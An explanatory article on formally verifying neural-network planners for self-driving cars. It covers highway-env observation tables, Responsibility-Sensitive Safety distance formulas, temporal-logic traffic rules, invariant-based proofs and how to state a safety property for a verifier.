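# Verifying the safety of self-driving planning networks in scenarios with several vehicles

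## What a planning network observes and what verification proves

In some self-driving car designs, a neural network decides every second or so whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. Formal verification means trying either to prove mathematically that the network never makes a bad decision in a stated class of traffic situations, or to find a situation in that class where it does.

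*Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (Wan, Li and Kusari, 2024) divides self-driving into perception, decision-making and control. Perception turns raw sensor data into estimates of where the car is and how the objects around it are moving. Decision-making uses those estimates to choose an action, and control carries it out. A planning network handles decision-making by mapping the observed traffic situation to a manoeuvre or an acceleration. The car it plans for is called the ego vehicle.

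Neural networks are relatively new to planning for self-driving cars. In *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, Leurent and Mercat (2019) wrote that the vast majority of planners still used hand-written rules, which handle a narrow set of situations and scale poorly to scenes where other drivers react. Five years later, Wan and colleagues found that rules were still dominant. They attributed this to the opacity of networks, because engineers of safety-critical systems prefer a somewhat worse decision that they can explain. Verification addresses the same concern by proving limits on what a network can do, though the network itself remains opaque.

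### A table instead of an image

Proving a claim about every input in a set requires an exact description of the set. Take a claim about a slower car 10 to 50 metres ahead. If the network's input is a short table with the position and speed of each nearby vehicle, the description is an interval for distance and another for speed. If the input is a camera image, the description must cover every picture the camera could produce of such a car, including at dusk, in rain and in any colour. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) draws this contrast, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there is no established method for modelling the range of images a system may meet in the real world.

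The size of image inputs adds to the difficulty. In highway-env, an open-source driving simulator on which many of these planners run, one sample configuration gives the network four stacked greyscale frames of 128 by 64 pixels. That is 32,768 numbers, compared with 25 in the simulator's default table.

To verify a camera-driven controller, researchers often replace the camera with a model, an approach that *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes as practical. One version trains a generative network to produce the camera image for a given position and speed, then verifies the generator and controller together. The proof holds for the generated images, and it can still be imprecise. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), a wide range of positions produced a wide range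 of pixel values, which led to loose bounds on the controller's actions.

Verifying the planning network on its input table avoids these problems, but the proof assumes that the table is correct. Intervals can account for small measurement errors, though not for a lorry that perception missed.

### The highway-env table

Edouard Leurent released highway-env in 2018, and the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source tools for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), now maintains it. The foundation's *Observations* page defines the input as an array with V rows, one for each vehicle, and F columns, one for each feature, which is a single number about that vehicle. The default features are presence, a flag that marks the row as a real vehicle; x and y, the position along and across the road; and vx and vy, the velocity in the same two directions. The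 first row always describes the ego vehicle. Any other vehicle with its own row is an observed vehicle, so a five-row array has room for four.

An example in the documentation shows how the simulator fills a row. The ego vehicle is at x = 5 and moves at 15 m/s, while another vehicle is at x = −10 and moves at 12 m/s. Subtracting the ego's values gives −15 and −3, which means the other vehicle is 15 metres behind and 3 m/s slower. The simulator then normalises each number by dividing it by the top of its range, here 100 metres and 20 m/s, so both entries become −0.15. The simulator doesn't do the subtraction for the ego row, which therefore contains the ego's absolute position and speed, 0.05 and 0.75 after division.

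Anything beyond the end of a range becomes −1 or 1. In the documentation's 15-row table, five of the nine other vehicles have x = 1, so they are at least 100 metres ahead, but the network gets no information about how much further. The last five rows are all zeros because the simulator had no vehicles to put there. Without the presence flag, which is 1 for a vehicle and 0 for an empty row, an empty row would look the same as a vehicle at exactly the ego's position and speed. By default, the Farama Foundation's source code lists the nearest vehicles first, leaves out those behind the ego vehicle, and can include obstacles on the road.

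Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) print six complete tables in *BXRL* from their own port of the simulator. They picked each by hand from a moment two decisions before a crash. In the following case, the network had chosen to speed up.

| Row | presence | x | y | vx | vy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.321 | 0 |
| Vehicle 1 | 1.000 | −0.021 | −0.750 | −0.066 | 0 |
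| Vehicle 2 | 1.000 | −0.023 | −0.250 | −0.067 | 0 |
| Vehicle 3 | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0 | −0.066 | 0 |
| Vehicle 4 | 1.000 | 0.191 | −0.500 | −0.053 | 0 |

The road has four lanes, each 0.25 wide in the y column, so the ego vehicle is in the rightmost lane, and vehicle 3, with a relative y of 0, is directly ahead of it. The scale in metres has to be inferred. In highway-env's default ranges, one unit of velocity is twice the simulator's maximum speed, and one unit of x, in metres, is five times the maximum speed in m/s. The port's highest target speed is 30 m/s, and the highest ego velocity in the six tables is 0.375. If these correspond, a unit of velocity is 80 m/s and a unit of x is 200 metres. Vehicle 3 would then be about 18 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and about 5 m/s slower, with the ego vehicle travelling at 26 m/s. Vehicles 1 and 2 are a few metres back in other lanes, so the rule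 that leaves out vehicles behind evidently doesn't apply to those that are nearly alongside.

### From the table to a manoeuvre

*Robust RL with LLM-Driven Data Synthesis and Policy Adaptation for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the straightforward way to use such a table, which is to join the rows end to end and feed the resulting list to an ordinary network with one output per action. The Farama Foundation's *Actions* page lists five manoeuvres: LANE_LEFT, IDLE, LANE_RIGHT, FASTER and SLOWER. The network scores each manoeuvre, and the vehicle takes the one with the highest score.

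A manoeuvre only changes the target lane or the target speed. Simpler controllers then steer and accelerate towards the target, 15 times per decision in the port by Rachum and colleagues. The simulator treats unavailable manoeuvres, such as a lane change off the edge of the road, as IDLE. If a network scores LANE_RIGHT highest in the rightmost lane, the car therefore stays in its lane, and a safety claim that forbids that output there would cause a false alarm.

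Some networks output a probability for each manoeuvre and choose one at random according to those probabilities. A proof about the top-scoring manoeuvre applies to such a network only if the car always takes that manoeuvre instead. Other planners, such as the network that Wan and colleagues trained, set throttle and steering directly rather than choosing a manoeuvre.

### How many vehicles planners observe

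Rachum and colleagues keep the default of five rows. Wan and colleagues use seven, for the ego vehicle and the vehicles ahead and behind in its own lane and the lanes to either side. Wu and colleagues use 15 rows, with absolute coordinates and no normalisation, and include vehicles behind the ego vehicle. Leurent and Mercat also gave their plain network 15 rows of seven features each, or 105 numbers. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to drive the simulated cars and lorries in a test environment. The policy observes the 16 nearest neighbours and the local road geometry.

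A plain network is sensitive to the order of its rows. Swapping two vehicles in the list can change the manoeuvre although the traffic is the same, and 14 vehicles have about 87 billion possible orders. Leurent and Mercat dealt with this by means of attention, a mechanism that weighs the vehicles against one another. Their network first encodes every vehicle with the same weights. From the ego vehicle's encoding it computes a query vector q, and from each vehicle's encoding a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The output is a weighted sum:

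output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with w = softmax(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and softmax turns the products into positive weights that add up to one. A sum can have any number of terms, and their order doesn't change its value, so the network doesn't need a fixed ordering or empty rows. The attention network also drove better at a simulated intersection, where it learned when to slow down and when to use a gap, while the plain network learned to accelerate and crashed often.

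In *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network...*, Contreras, Poh and colleagues (2026) retrained a newer design of this type with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 observed vehicles, in traffic that grew denser along with the limit. Average speed fell by 15% to 30% with each increase. Although such a network accepts different numbers of vehicles, a proof about tables with four observed vehicles does not by itself cover tables with five, because they are different sets of inputs.

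### Properties, verifiers and counterexamples

Much of the verification work concerns ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit computes max(0, w·x + b), a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, with negative results replaced by zero. The plain baselines of Wu and colleagues have two hidden layers of 256 such units. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the scores change linearly with the inputs, and verifiers use this. Networks with attention lack this property because attention multiplies computed quantities together and applies a softmax. Most of the formal tools in Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, accept plain or convolutional networks.

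The input region X is the set of all inputs that a claim covers, usually an interval for each feature plus any constraints between features. A property states that every input in the region leads to an output in a safe set S:

for all x in X, f(x) is in S

where f is the network. The crash table can serve as a starting point for one. Keep 23 of its numbers as they are. Let the x of vehicle 3 range from 0.05 to 0.10 and its vx from −0.08 to −0.05, which on the conversion above means a car 10 to 20 metres ahead and 4 to 6.4 m/s slower. Let the safe set contain all outputs in which some other manoeuvre scores higher than FASTER. The original table lies inside this region. If the network scores FASTER highest on it, the table is a counterexample, an input in the region with an unsafe output, and a single one refutes the property.

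Readers who compare papers need to know whether the notation describes the safe or the unsafe outputs, because confusing the two makes a proof of safety look like a refutation. Marzari and colleagues define the output set as the unsafe one, so a violation is an input whose output falls inside it, but their worked example uses the safe condition.

A verifier is a program that takes the network and the property and either proves the property, returns a counterexample, or stops without an answer. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Soundness matters more, because a proof from an unsound verifier can't be trusted. Completeness is convenient but can require a great deal of computation, since the problem is NP-hard and the worst-case running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the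 size of the network. A sound but incomplete verifier may stop without an answer even when the property is true.

A simulation tests the network only at individual points in its input space. Contreras and colleagues ran their trained planner 500 times on the highway task, and no run ended early, as it would have after a crash. If the runs were independent, this result supports a failure rate below about 0.6% per run, at 95% confidence, in traffic from the same generator. It does not show whether some table with a car 12 metres ahead would make the network accelerate. Testing on a grid also leaves gaps. Ten values each for the distance and speed of four vehicles already make 100 million tables, with untested space between them. A proof over the region covers all of that space, but it does not estimate how often the car meets any part of it.

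*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) exhaustively characterises the unsafe behaviours, in straight-line driving, of two networks trained in highway-env. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. The paper also found a significant gap between the written specification of the driving task and the simulator meant to implement it, so even an exhaustive result about the modelled car may not hold for the simulated one.

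The example property above also covers only one decision. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, as small errors add up. Closed-loop verification addresses this by adding a model of how the vehicles move over time, but it requires much more computation.

### Vehicles observed, varied and on the road

The phrase "verified with five vehicles" is ambiguous, and it is easy to misread because highway-env has two settings named vehicles_count. In the default scene on the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, vehicles_count is 50 and sets how much traffic the simulator puts on the road. In the observation settings, it defaults to 5 and sets the number of rows in the observation table, including the row for the ego vehicle.

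The property also determines how many of the observed vehicles are varied, meaning that their features range over intervals. In the example built on the crash table, there are fifty other vehicles on the road, the network observes four of them, and the property varies only vehicle 3. Vehicles 1, 2 and 4 have exact positions and speeds. If vehicle 2 were a metre further back, the table would fall outside the region and the proof would not apply. Varying all four vehicles would require intervals for up to 16 features, with the presence flags fixed at 1, and verification generally becomes harder as the region grows.

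A property of a network with 15 rows can be proved for two cars, one of which varies, with the 13 empty rows set to zero. The proof then covers an almost empty road but not the same two cars in traffic, because each additional vehicle replaces a row of zeros with values that the proof doesn't cover.

Vehicles without a row in the table cannot affect the manoeuvre, but they can still collide with the ego vehicle. Under the default settings, a car approaching fast from well behind has no row. In dense traffic, the four nearest vehicles may all be in other lanes, so the car ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane has no row either. The network can satisfy a property on every table in its region and still drive into either car.

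## Deriving a network property from a driving-safety requirement

The basic safety requirement for a self-driving car, called the ego vehicle, is that it does not cause a collision. A verifier can't check this directly on a planning network, because the network outputs one manoeuvre for each input table, while a collision usually results from several decisions. For example, if the ego vehicle speeds up with a car 60 metres ahead, it won't hit that car in the next second, but it may be unable to stop if the car brakes hard a few seconds later.

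*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a busy highway with vehicles on all sides. If those vehicles steer into it, no manoeuvre prevents a crash. This situation arises on every highway with more than two lanes, so a car that had to avoid it could not drive at all. No car can be guaranteed never to be in a collision, so the requirement needs the word "cause".

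Whether a driver caused a collision depends partly on blame, which a table of positions and speeds does not record. The driver behind is normally at fault in a rear-end collision, but not if the car in front rolled backwards down a hill. Tort law deals with such cases through the duty of care, the principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers meet this duty by making reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do.

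Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed writing these assumptions down as numbers. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that nobody has given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops, but it gives no figure for that distance. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, points out that verification requires a numerical value. One earlier verification project assumed 5 metres, which a car at 30 m/s covers in a sixth of a second.

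### The RSS safe distance

In the single-lane case, the ego vehicle follows a lead vehicle and neither car reverses. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the lead vehicle suddenly brakes as hard as the model permits. The ego vehicle accelerates as hard as it can during its reaction time, then brakes at a moderate rate until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap between the front of the ego vehicle and the back of the lead vehicle that prevents a collision in this worst case.

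Let v be the ego vehicle's speed and u the lead vehicle's speed. The four assumptions are the reaction time ρ, the ego vehicle's maximum acceleration a, the minimum rate b at which it brakes after the reaction time, and the lead vehicle's maximum braking rate c.

During the reaction time the ego vehicle travels vρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v + aρ. A car that brakes from speed s at rate b takes s/b seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it travels s²/2b. The ego vehicle's braking distance is therefore (v + aρ)²/2b. Meanwhile the lead vehicle moves u²/2c before it stops, which reduces the gap that the ego vehicle needs. Together these give:

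d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c)

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the reaction time is 1 s, the ego vehicle accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the lead vehicle brakes at up to 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's travel while reacting, at its initial speed | 30 × 1 | 30 |
| Extra travel from accelerating while reacting | ½ × 2 × 1² | 1 |
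| Ego vehicle's braking distance, from 32 m/s | 32² / (2 × 4) | 128 |
| Lead vehicle's braking distance | 30² / (2 × 8) | −56.25 |
| Safe distance | | 102.75 |

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but it also rules out a collision on the way because the lead vehicle brakes harder than the ego vehicle. Once their speeds are equal, the lead vehicle is slower until both have stopped, so the gap can only shrink. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. If the lead vehicle starts out much faster, the sum can be negative, and then any positive gap is enough.

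Hasuo (2022) complains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the logic of RSS, that proofs of this kind existed only on paper, where human error is easy to imagine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) then proved the safety and optimality of the longitudinal part of RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The following distances come from changing one of them at a time.

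| Changed assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 102.75 m |
| Reaction time 0.3 s instead of 1 s | 69.9 m |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 60.1 m |
| Lead vehicle brakes at up to 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 114 m |
| Lead vehicle stops instantly | 159 m |

The second row uses values that Hasuo quotes from a calibration of RSS on recorded driving. Reacting 0.7 s sooner shortens the distance by almost 33 metres. Of this, 21 metres is the distance the car would travel in 0.7 s at its initial speed, and most of the rest is saved because the car starts braking at 30.6 m/s rather than 32 m/s.

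The original assumptions give a safe distance of about 96 metres for the values in the previous section's crash table. The car ahead was about 18 metres away, measured from a point on one car to a point on the other, so the gap between the bumpers was shorter.

RSS also defines what a car must do when the gap becomes too small. During the reaction time, the car may do anything up to its maximum acceleration. It must then brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS adds a lateral safe distance and treats a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too small. A car closing on the one ahead must brake if the lengthwise distance was the last to become too small, and a car drifting towards its neighbour must stop drifting if the lateral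 distance was.

When several vehicles are nearby, the ego vehicle can work out its response to each one separately. Each response sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this works only because they chose the rules carefully. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. Because the responses are separate, a requirement about four vehicles can be written for verification as a list of conditions about one vehicle each. The network doesn't split up this way, since every row of the table can affect its output.

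### Assumptions about other road users

Three of the four assumptions describe the ego vehicle, and its manufacturer can measure or control them. The fourth is the maximum braking of the lead vehicle, a car the manufacturer may know nothing about.

The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, deals with assumptions of this kind. According to IEEE's presentation *Overview of P2846* (2022), the binding part of the standard is a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, in a set of common driving scenarios. These assumptions concern kinematic properties, such as speed and acceleration. A safety model that covers following another car would therefore have to assume some limit on how hard that car brakes.

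*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves refinement to regulators or manufacturers, including decisions about how the conditions in which a car is designed to operate affect the assumptions it needs. The standard also doesn't prescribe how the ego vehicle should behave or how to test conformity, and *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that it does not guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with one another. Two manufacturers could both account for the lead vehicle's braking but choose different limits for it.

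The values have to come from another source. According to a summary by IEEE (2024), a companion document, IEEE 3321, offers ways to identify values in a given context, update them as a scenario unfolds and validate the choice. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the standard's method and took numerical bounds from the UniD traffic dataset. These bounds are better than guesses, but they describe the traffic in the dataset, and another driver may brake harder than anyone in it. The working group is still extending the standard, and IEEE (2026) announced an amendment in May 2026 with additional scenarios and road users.

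### Traffic rules as formulas

A safe-distance requirement can be checked at a single moment, but many traffic rules concern the order and timing of events. Temporal logic can express such rules. In its notation, G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment from now on". Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities such as speed, adds time limits, so F[0,5] means "at some moment within the next five seconds".

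Rizaldi formalised parts of the German traffic code in two stages. The first translates the legal text into temporal logic but leaves the individual terms undefined. The second defines each term exactly in the theorem prover Isabelle, using a safe-distance formula and a method for detecting which lane a car is in. The second stage is a large part of the work because a concept like overtaking depends on the geometry of lanes and vehicles.

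The German rule on overtaking says, among other things, that a driver who pulls out to the left must not endanger following road users and must return to the right lane as soon as possible. A simplified formula for these two duties is:

G(pull_out → clear_behind) ∧ G((passed ∧ clear_right) → F[0,5] right_lane)

The arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". The first half requires the nearest car behind in the left lane to be at a safe distance whenever the ego vehicle pulls out. The second half requires the ego vehicle to be back in the right lane within five seconds once it has passed the slower car and has room on the right. Five seconds is an arbitrary reading of "as soon as possible", but the formula needs a specific number.

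A single-decision property can express the first half of the rule. Pulling out is the output LANE_LEFT, and the gap behind can be calculated from the network's input table. The property is that the network never scores LANE_LEFT highest when the table shows a car too close behind in the left lane. If a verifier proves this for every table the network can receive while driving, this half of the rule holds at every decision. However, the table must have a row for the car behind, and under highway-env's default settings it has one only if that car is nearly alongside.

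The second half of the rule is harder to express as a network property. One table doesn't show whether the ego vehicle has just overtaken the car that is behind it and to its right, or has been ahead of that car all along. Returning within five seconds also depends on several decisions and on the steering controller. A property could require LANE_RIGHT as soon as there is room, but this is stricter than the rule, because a network that waited one second before moving over would satisfy the rule but violate the property.

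Such rules are often checked against whole drives instead. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, point out that a car can weave from side to side or drift slowly towards failure while each individual state looks safe. They scored recorded runs of learned policies against rules written in signal temporal logic. The score is positive if a run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it, and its size shows by how much. One test used 100 runs in a Mario Kart game. This is testing, so it does not prove anything about unrecorded runs.

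RSS began as equations of motion. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restated the RSS rules in a logic of obligation and permission, under which a car must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively. The paper deliberately leaves out the equations that govern the cars, so its conclusions cover the planner's choices but not stopping distances.

### From one decision to an unlimited drive

The rule against hitting the car ahead is G(gap > 0). This half of the overtaking formula is harder than it looks, because the gap isn't one of the network's outputs. It depends on how the cars move after the current decision and every later one. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, a method that connects such a rule to the network's outputs.

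The derivation needs a set of permitted actions for each state and an invariant, a condition on the state that, once true, stays true after every control step. A theorem prover first shows, without reference to any network, that permitted actions preserve the invariant and that the invariant rules out a collision. A network verifier then shows that the network chooses a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. If both proofs succeed, a car that starts in a state satisfying the invariant will continue to satisfy it, however long the drive.

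*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* illustrates this with a deliberately unrealistic car before turning to highway driving. The car moves along a line and must keep its position p positive. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The controller may choose any velocity for which p + Tv > 0, and the invariant is p > 0.

The proof takes only a few lines. The position changes at a constant rate between decisions. If it is positive now and would still be positive after T seconds, it is positive at every moment in between, including the moment of the next decision. The same argument then applies to that decision and to all later ones. For a network f that reads the position and returns a velocity, the property to verify is:

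for all p > 0, p + T·f(p) > 0

When T = 0.5 s, a network that always returns −p satisfies the property, because p − 0.5p is positive whenever p is. A network that always returns −1 violates it, and p = 0.4 is a counterexample because the car would move to −0.1. If the controller runs once a second (T = 1 s), the first network also fails, since p − p is zero. A proof therefore applies to a network running at a particular decision interval.

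*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* uses a tool called ModelPlex to derive the condition on the right. ModelPlex turns a set of permitted actions, already proved safe, into a formula relating the state before a decision to the state after it. Teuber and colleagues proved in general that if a sound verifier finds no state in which the invariant holds and this formula fails, then the car with the network in control has the same safety guarantee as the permitted actions. This guarantee has no time limit, even though the verifier only has to analyse one decision. Guarantees from closed-loop tools cover a fixed period, often only seconds.

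Finding the right invariant is the difficult part, and "no collision so far" is generally too weak. Suppose a car is 8 metres behind another, closing at 10 m/s, and can brake at 5 m/s², while the other keeps a constant speed. The gap would shrink by 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres before the speeds matched, so a crash is already unavoidable. But no action causes a collision within the next tenth of a second, so a property covering only that period would allow every action. In their cruise-control example, Teuber and colleagues use the invariant p > 0 and 2bp ≥ w², where p is the distance to the car ahead, b the braking rate and w the relative speed. This describes the states from which emergency braking still prevents a crash.

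RSS provides a similar invariant for a lead vehicle that may brake. Without the reaction-time terms, its formula gives the gap the ego vehicle needs to stop in time if it brakes immediately. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) uses this form of the RSS distance and handles delay separately, in the rule for switching to a backup controller. For two cars at 30 m/s and the braking rates above, the distance is 112.5 − 56.25 = 56.25 metres.

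An acceleration is then permitted if the cars will still satisfy the invariant at the next decision, even if the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² from now on. At one decision per second, this condition is the full RSS formula with the maximum acceleration replaced by the chosen one.

| Gap, with both cars at 30 m/s | Permitted for the next second |
|---|---|
| Above 102.75 m | Any acceleration up to 2 m/s² |
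| 86.25 to 102.75 m | Holding speed, but not accelerating at 2 m/s² |
| 56.25 to 86.25 m | Braking only, for example at 2.1 m/s² or more at 70 m |
| Below 56.25 m | Nothing, because the state is outside the invariant |

If FASTER means accelerating at 2 m/s², the network must not choose it at any gap between 56.25 and 102.75 metres, and below 86.25 metres it must choose SLOWER. SLOWER is safe only if the controller brakes hard enough when carrying it out. The full property repeats these requirements for every combination of speeds. Because the formula contains squared speeds, it can't be given directly to verifiers that accept only linear conditions.

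The example property in the previous section, which forbade FASTER with a slower car 10 to 20 metres ahead, now looks less useful. At the speeds in the crash table, the ego vehicle needed a gap of more than 50 metres to stop in the worst case. All the tables that the property covers are therefore outside the invariant. A network could satisfy the property and still drive into those situations, because the decision that leads to them is made earlier.

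Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise-control networks and checked them in this way. Analyses of these and a retrained version took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger original network, which had four layers of 64 units, chose a forbidden action on about 3% of its inputs. A forbidden action may not lead to a crash, because the permitted set may be stricter than necessary, so the researchers also simulated drives from the states the verifier had found, and at least one drive ended in a collision.

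### Objections to RSS-style requirements

The most common worry about these requirements is that they make a car too cautious. At 30 m/s, a gap of 102.75 metres is 3.4 seconds of driving, while the two-second gap many drivers learn would be 60 metres. Other drivers will move into the larger gap, and the ego vehicle then has to fall back again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic. They think the remedy is to choose better parameters. For example, guaranteeing that the ego vehicle will brake at 6 m/s² reduces the required gap to 60 metres. Hasuo describes another remedy, letting the car swerve as well as brake so that it needs less room.

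Caution can also be unsafe. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, argue that a system should judge cautiously whether a collision is avoidable, but not so cautiously that it prepares for impact when it could still steer or brake clear. A car that follows every collision rule may also never reach its destination. In an example from Kobayashi and colleagues, a car needs to stop on the hard shoulder but gets stuck in its lane because it considers only the distance ahead. An extension called goal-aware RSS adds intermediate goals, such as preparing to merge. The property derived above has no such goals, so a network that always chose SLOWER would satisfy it.

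A second objection is that the result depends on parameters whose true values nobody knows. The ego vehicle can't measure how good the brakes of the car ahead are, and its own braking depends on the road. If rain halved both braking rates, the safe distance at 30 m/s would rise from 102.75 to 174.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. The proof in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* doesn't have to be redone for new values, because it uses symbols for the parameters and holds for any values within the model's constraints. But new values change the permitted actions, so the network verifier has to run again, and a network that passed for a dry road may fail for a wet one.

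The assumptions about other people are harder to defend. Hasuo compares the excluded cases to a comet hitting the lead vehicle, for which nobody would blame the driver behind. But a lead vehicle also decelerates at far more than 8 m/s² when it runs into a stationary lorry, which is an ordinary motorway accident. Covering that case would require a following distance of 159 metres. The RSS reply is that the requirement is about not causing a collision, and that there would be no collisions if every road user kept to the assumptions and responded properly. When someone doesn't, the rules help to identify who was at fault, and the fifth rule still obliges the ego vehicle to avoid the crash if it can. This reply is reasonable as an account of liability but weaker as an assurance to the people in the car, so a report that a network "satisfies RSS" should state the braking limit assumed.

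Measurement errors also weaken the guarantee. If the lead vehicle is travelling at 29 m/s and the sensors report 30, the calculated distance is 3.7 metres too short. Hasuo cites work on making RSS rules tolerate such errors. A network property can tolerate them too, by requiring the network's action to be permitted at every true speed consistent with the reported one.

Finally, each RSS rule covers one type of scenario, and a complete set would need very many rules, each with its own proof. Hasuo thinks the effort is worthwhile because each rule needs to be proved only once and an incomplete set is already useful at runtime. A simple supervisor can let a complex planner drive as long as the safety condition holds and take over when the condition is about to fail. This protects the car in the scenarios that the rules cover without any proof about the planner, but the supervisor must be running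 whenever the car is driving.

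## Writing the property over bounded ranges of vehicles and features

A safe-distance rule is stated in metres and metres per second, but the network takes 25 normalised numbers and returns five scores, and a verifier accepts only constraints on those numbers and scores. Translating the rule starts with choosing the traffic situation, setting an interval for each feature in physical units, converting the intervals to normalised values, and deciding what the remaining input rows hold. The next steps are to add any constraints between vehicles, write the forbidden outputs, and negate the whole property for the verifier.

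In the example below, a slower car is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, close enough that the network must not choose FASTER. The example uses highway-env's default five-row table and the same scale as the crash table, where one unit of x is 200 metres and one unit of velocity is 80 m/s. FASTER means accelerating at 2 m/s² for one second. As in the RSS example, the ego vehicle can then brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² at most.

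### Choosing the situation and its intervals

A counterexample is most useful when the network had a better action available. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) uses a collision property for a small wheeled robot that covers only cases in which the robot drives forward into an obstacle although it could have turned towards a free side. On a highway, the equivalent of turning towards a free side is staying inside the invariant, where the ego vehicle can still brake in time. The gaps worth covering therefore range from the smallest that the invariant allows to the one at which FASTER becomes acceptable.

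Assume the ego vehicle travels at 24 to 26 m/s and the lead car is 2 to 5 m/s slower. The largest minimum gap the invariant requires is 56.9 metres, at 26 m/s behind a car at 21 m/s. The smallest gap at which FASTER is acceptable is 79.25 metres, at 24 m/s behind a car at 22 m/s. Between these two gaps, FASTER is wrong at every combination of speeds. An interval of 60 to 75 metres lies well within these limits.

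The gap is the distance from bumper to bumper, but x is the distance between the same point on each car. Adding one car length to the gap, which is 5 metres in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, gives an x of 65 to 80 metres.

| Feature | Physical range | Divide by | Range in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed | 24 to 26 m/s | 80 | 0.3 to 0.325 |
| Lead car's relative position | 65 to 80 m ahead | 200 | 0.325 to 0.4 |
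| Lead car's relative speed | −5 to −2 m/s | 80 | −0.0625 to −0.025 |

If a bound has too many decimals to write out, round it outwards. Rounding inwards removes a sliver of traffic from the proof.

The other features of these two cars stay fixed. Both presence flags are 1 and both sideways velocities are 0. The ego vehicle's y is 0.75, which is the rightmost lane, and its x is 1, which stands for any position beyond the first 200 metres of road. The lead car's y is 0 because it is in the same lane as the ego vehicle.

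The remaining three rows can hold zeros, the exact values of some recorded traffic, or more vehicles whose features vary. The first version of the property uses zeros, so the two cars are alone on the stretch of road that the network observes.

### Negating the property

The property holds if, for every table in the region, some other manoeuvre scores higher than FASTER. Most verifiers read a format called VNN-LIB, which cannot express "for every table". As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, VNN-LIB supports only satisfaction queries, which check whether any input meets a list of conditions. The writer therefore has to negate the property by hand and describe a counterexample.

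Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose output should always be below 7. The query is whether any input makes the output 7 or more. The input (0, 2) gives 22, so the query is satisfiable and the claim is false. A result of "unsatisfiable" would have proved the claim by showing that no such input exists.

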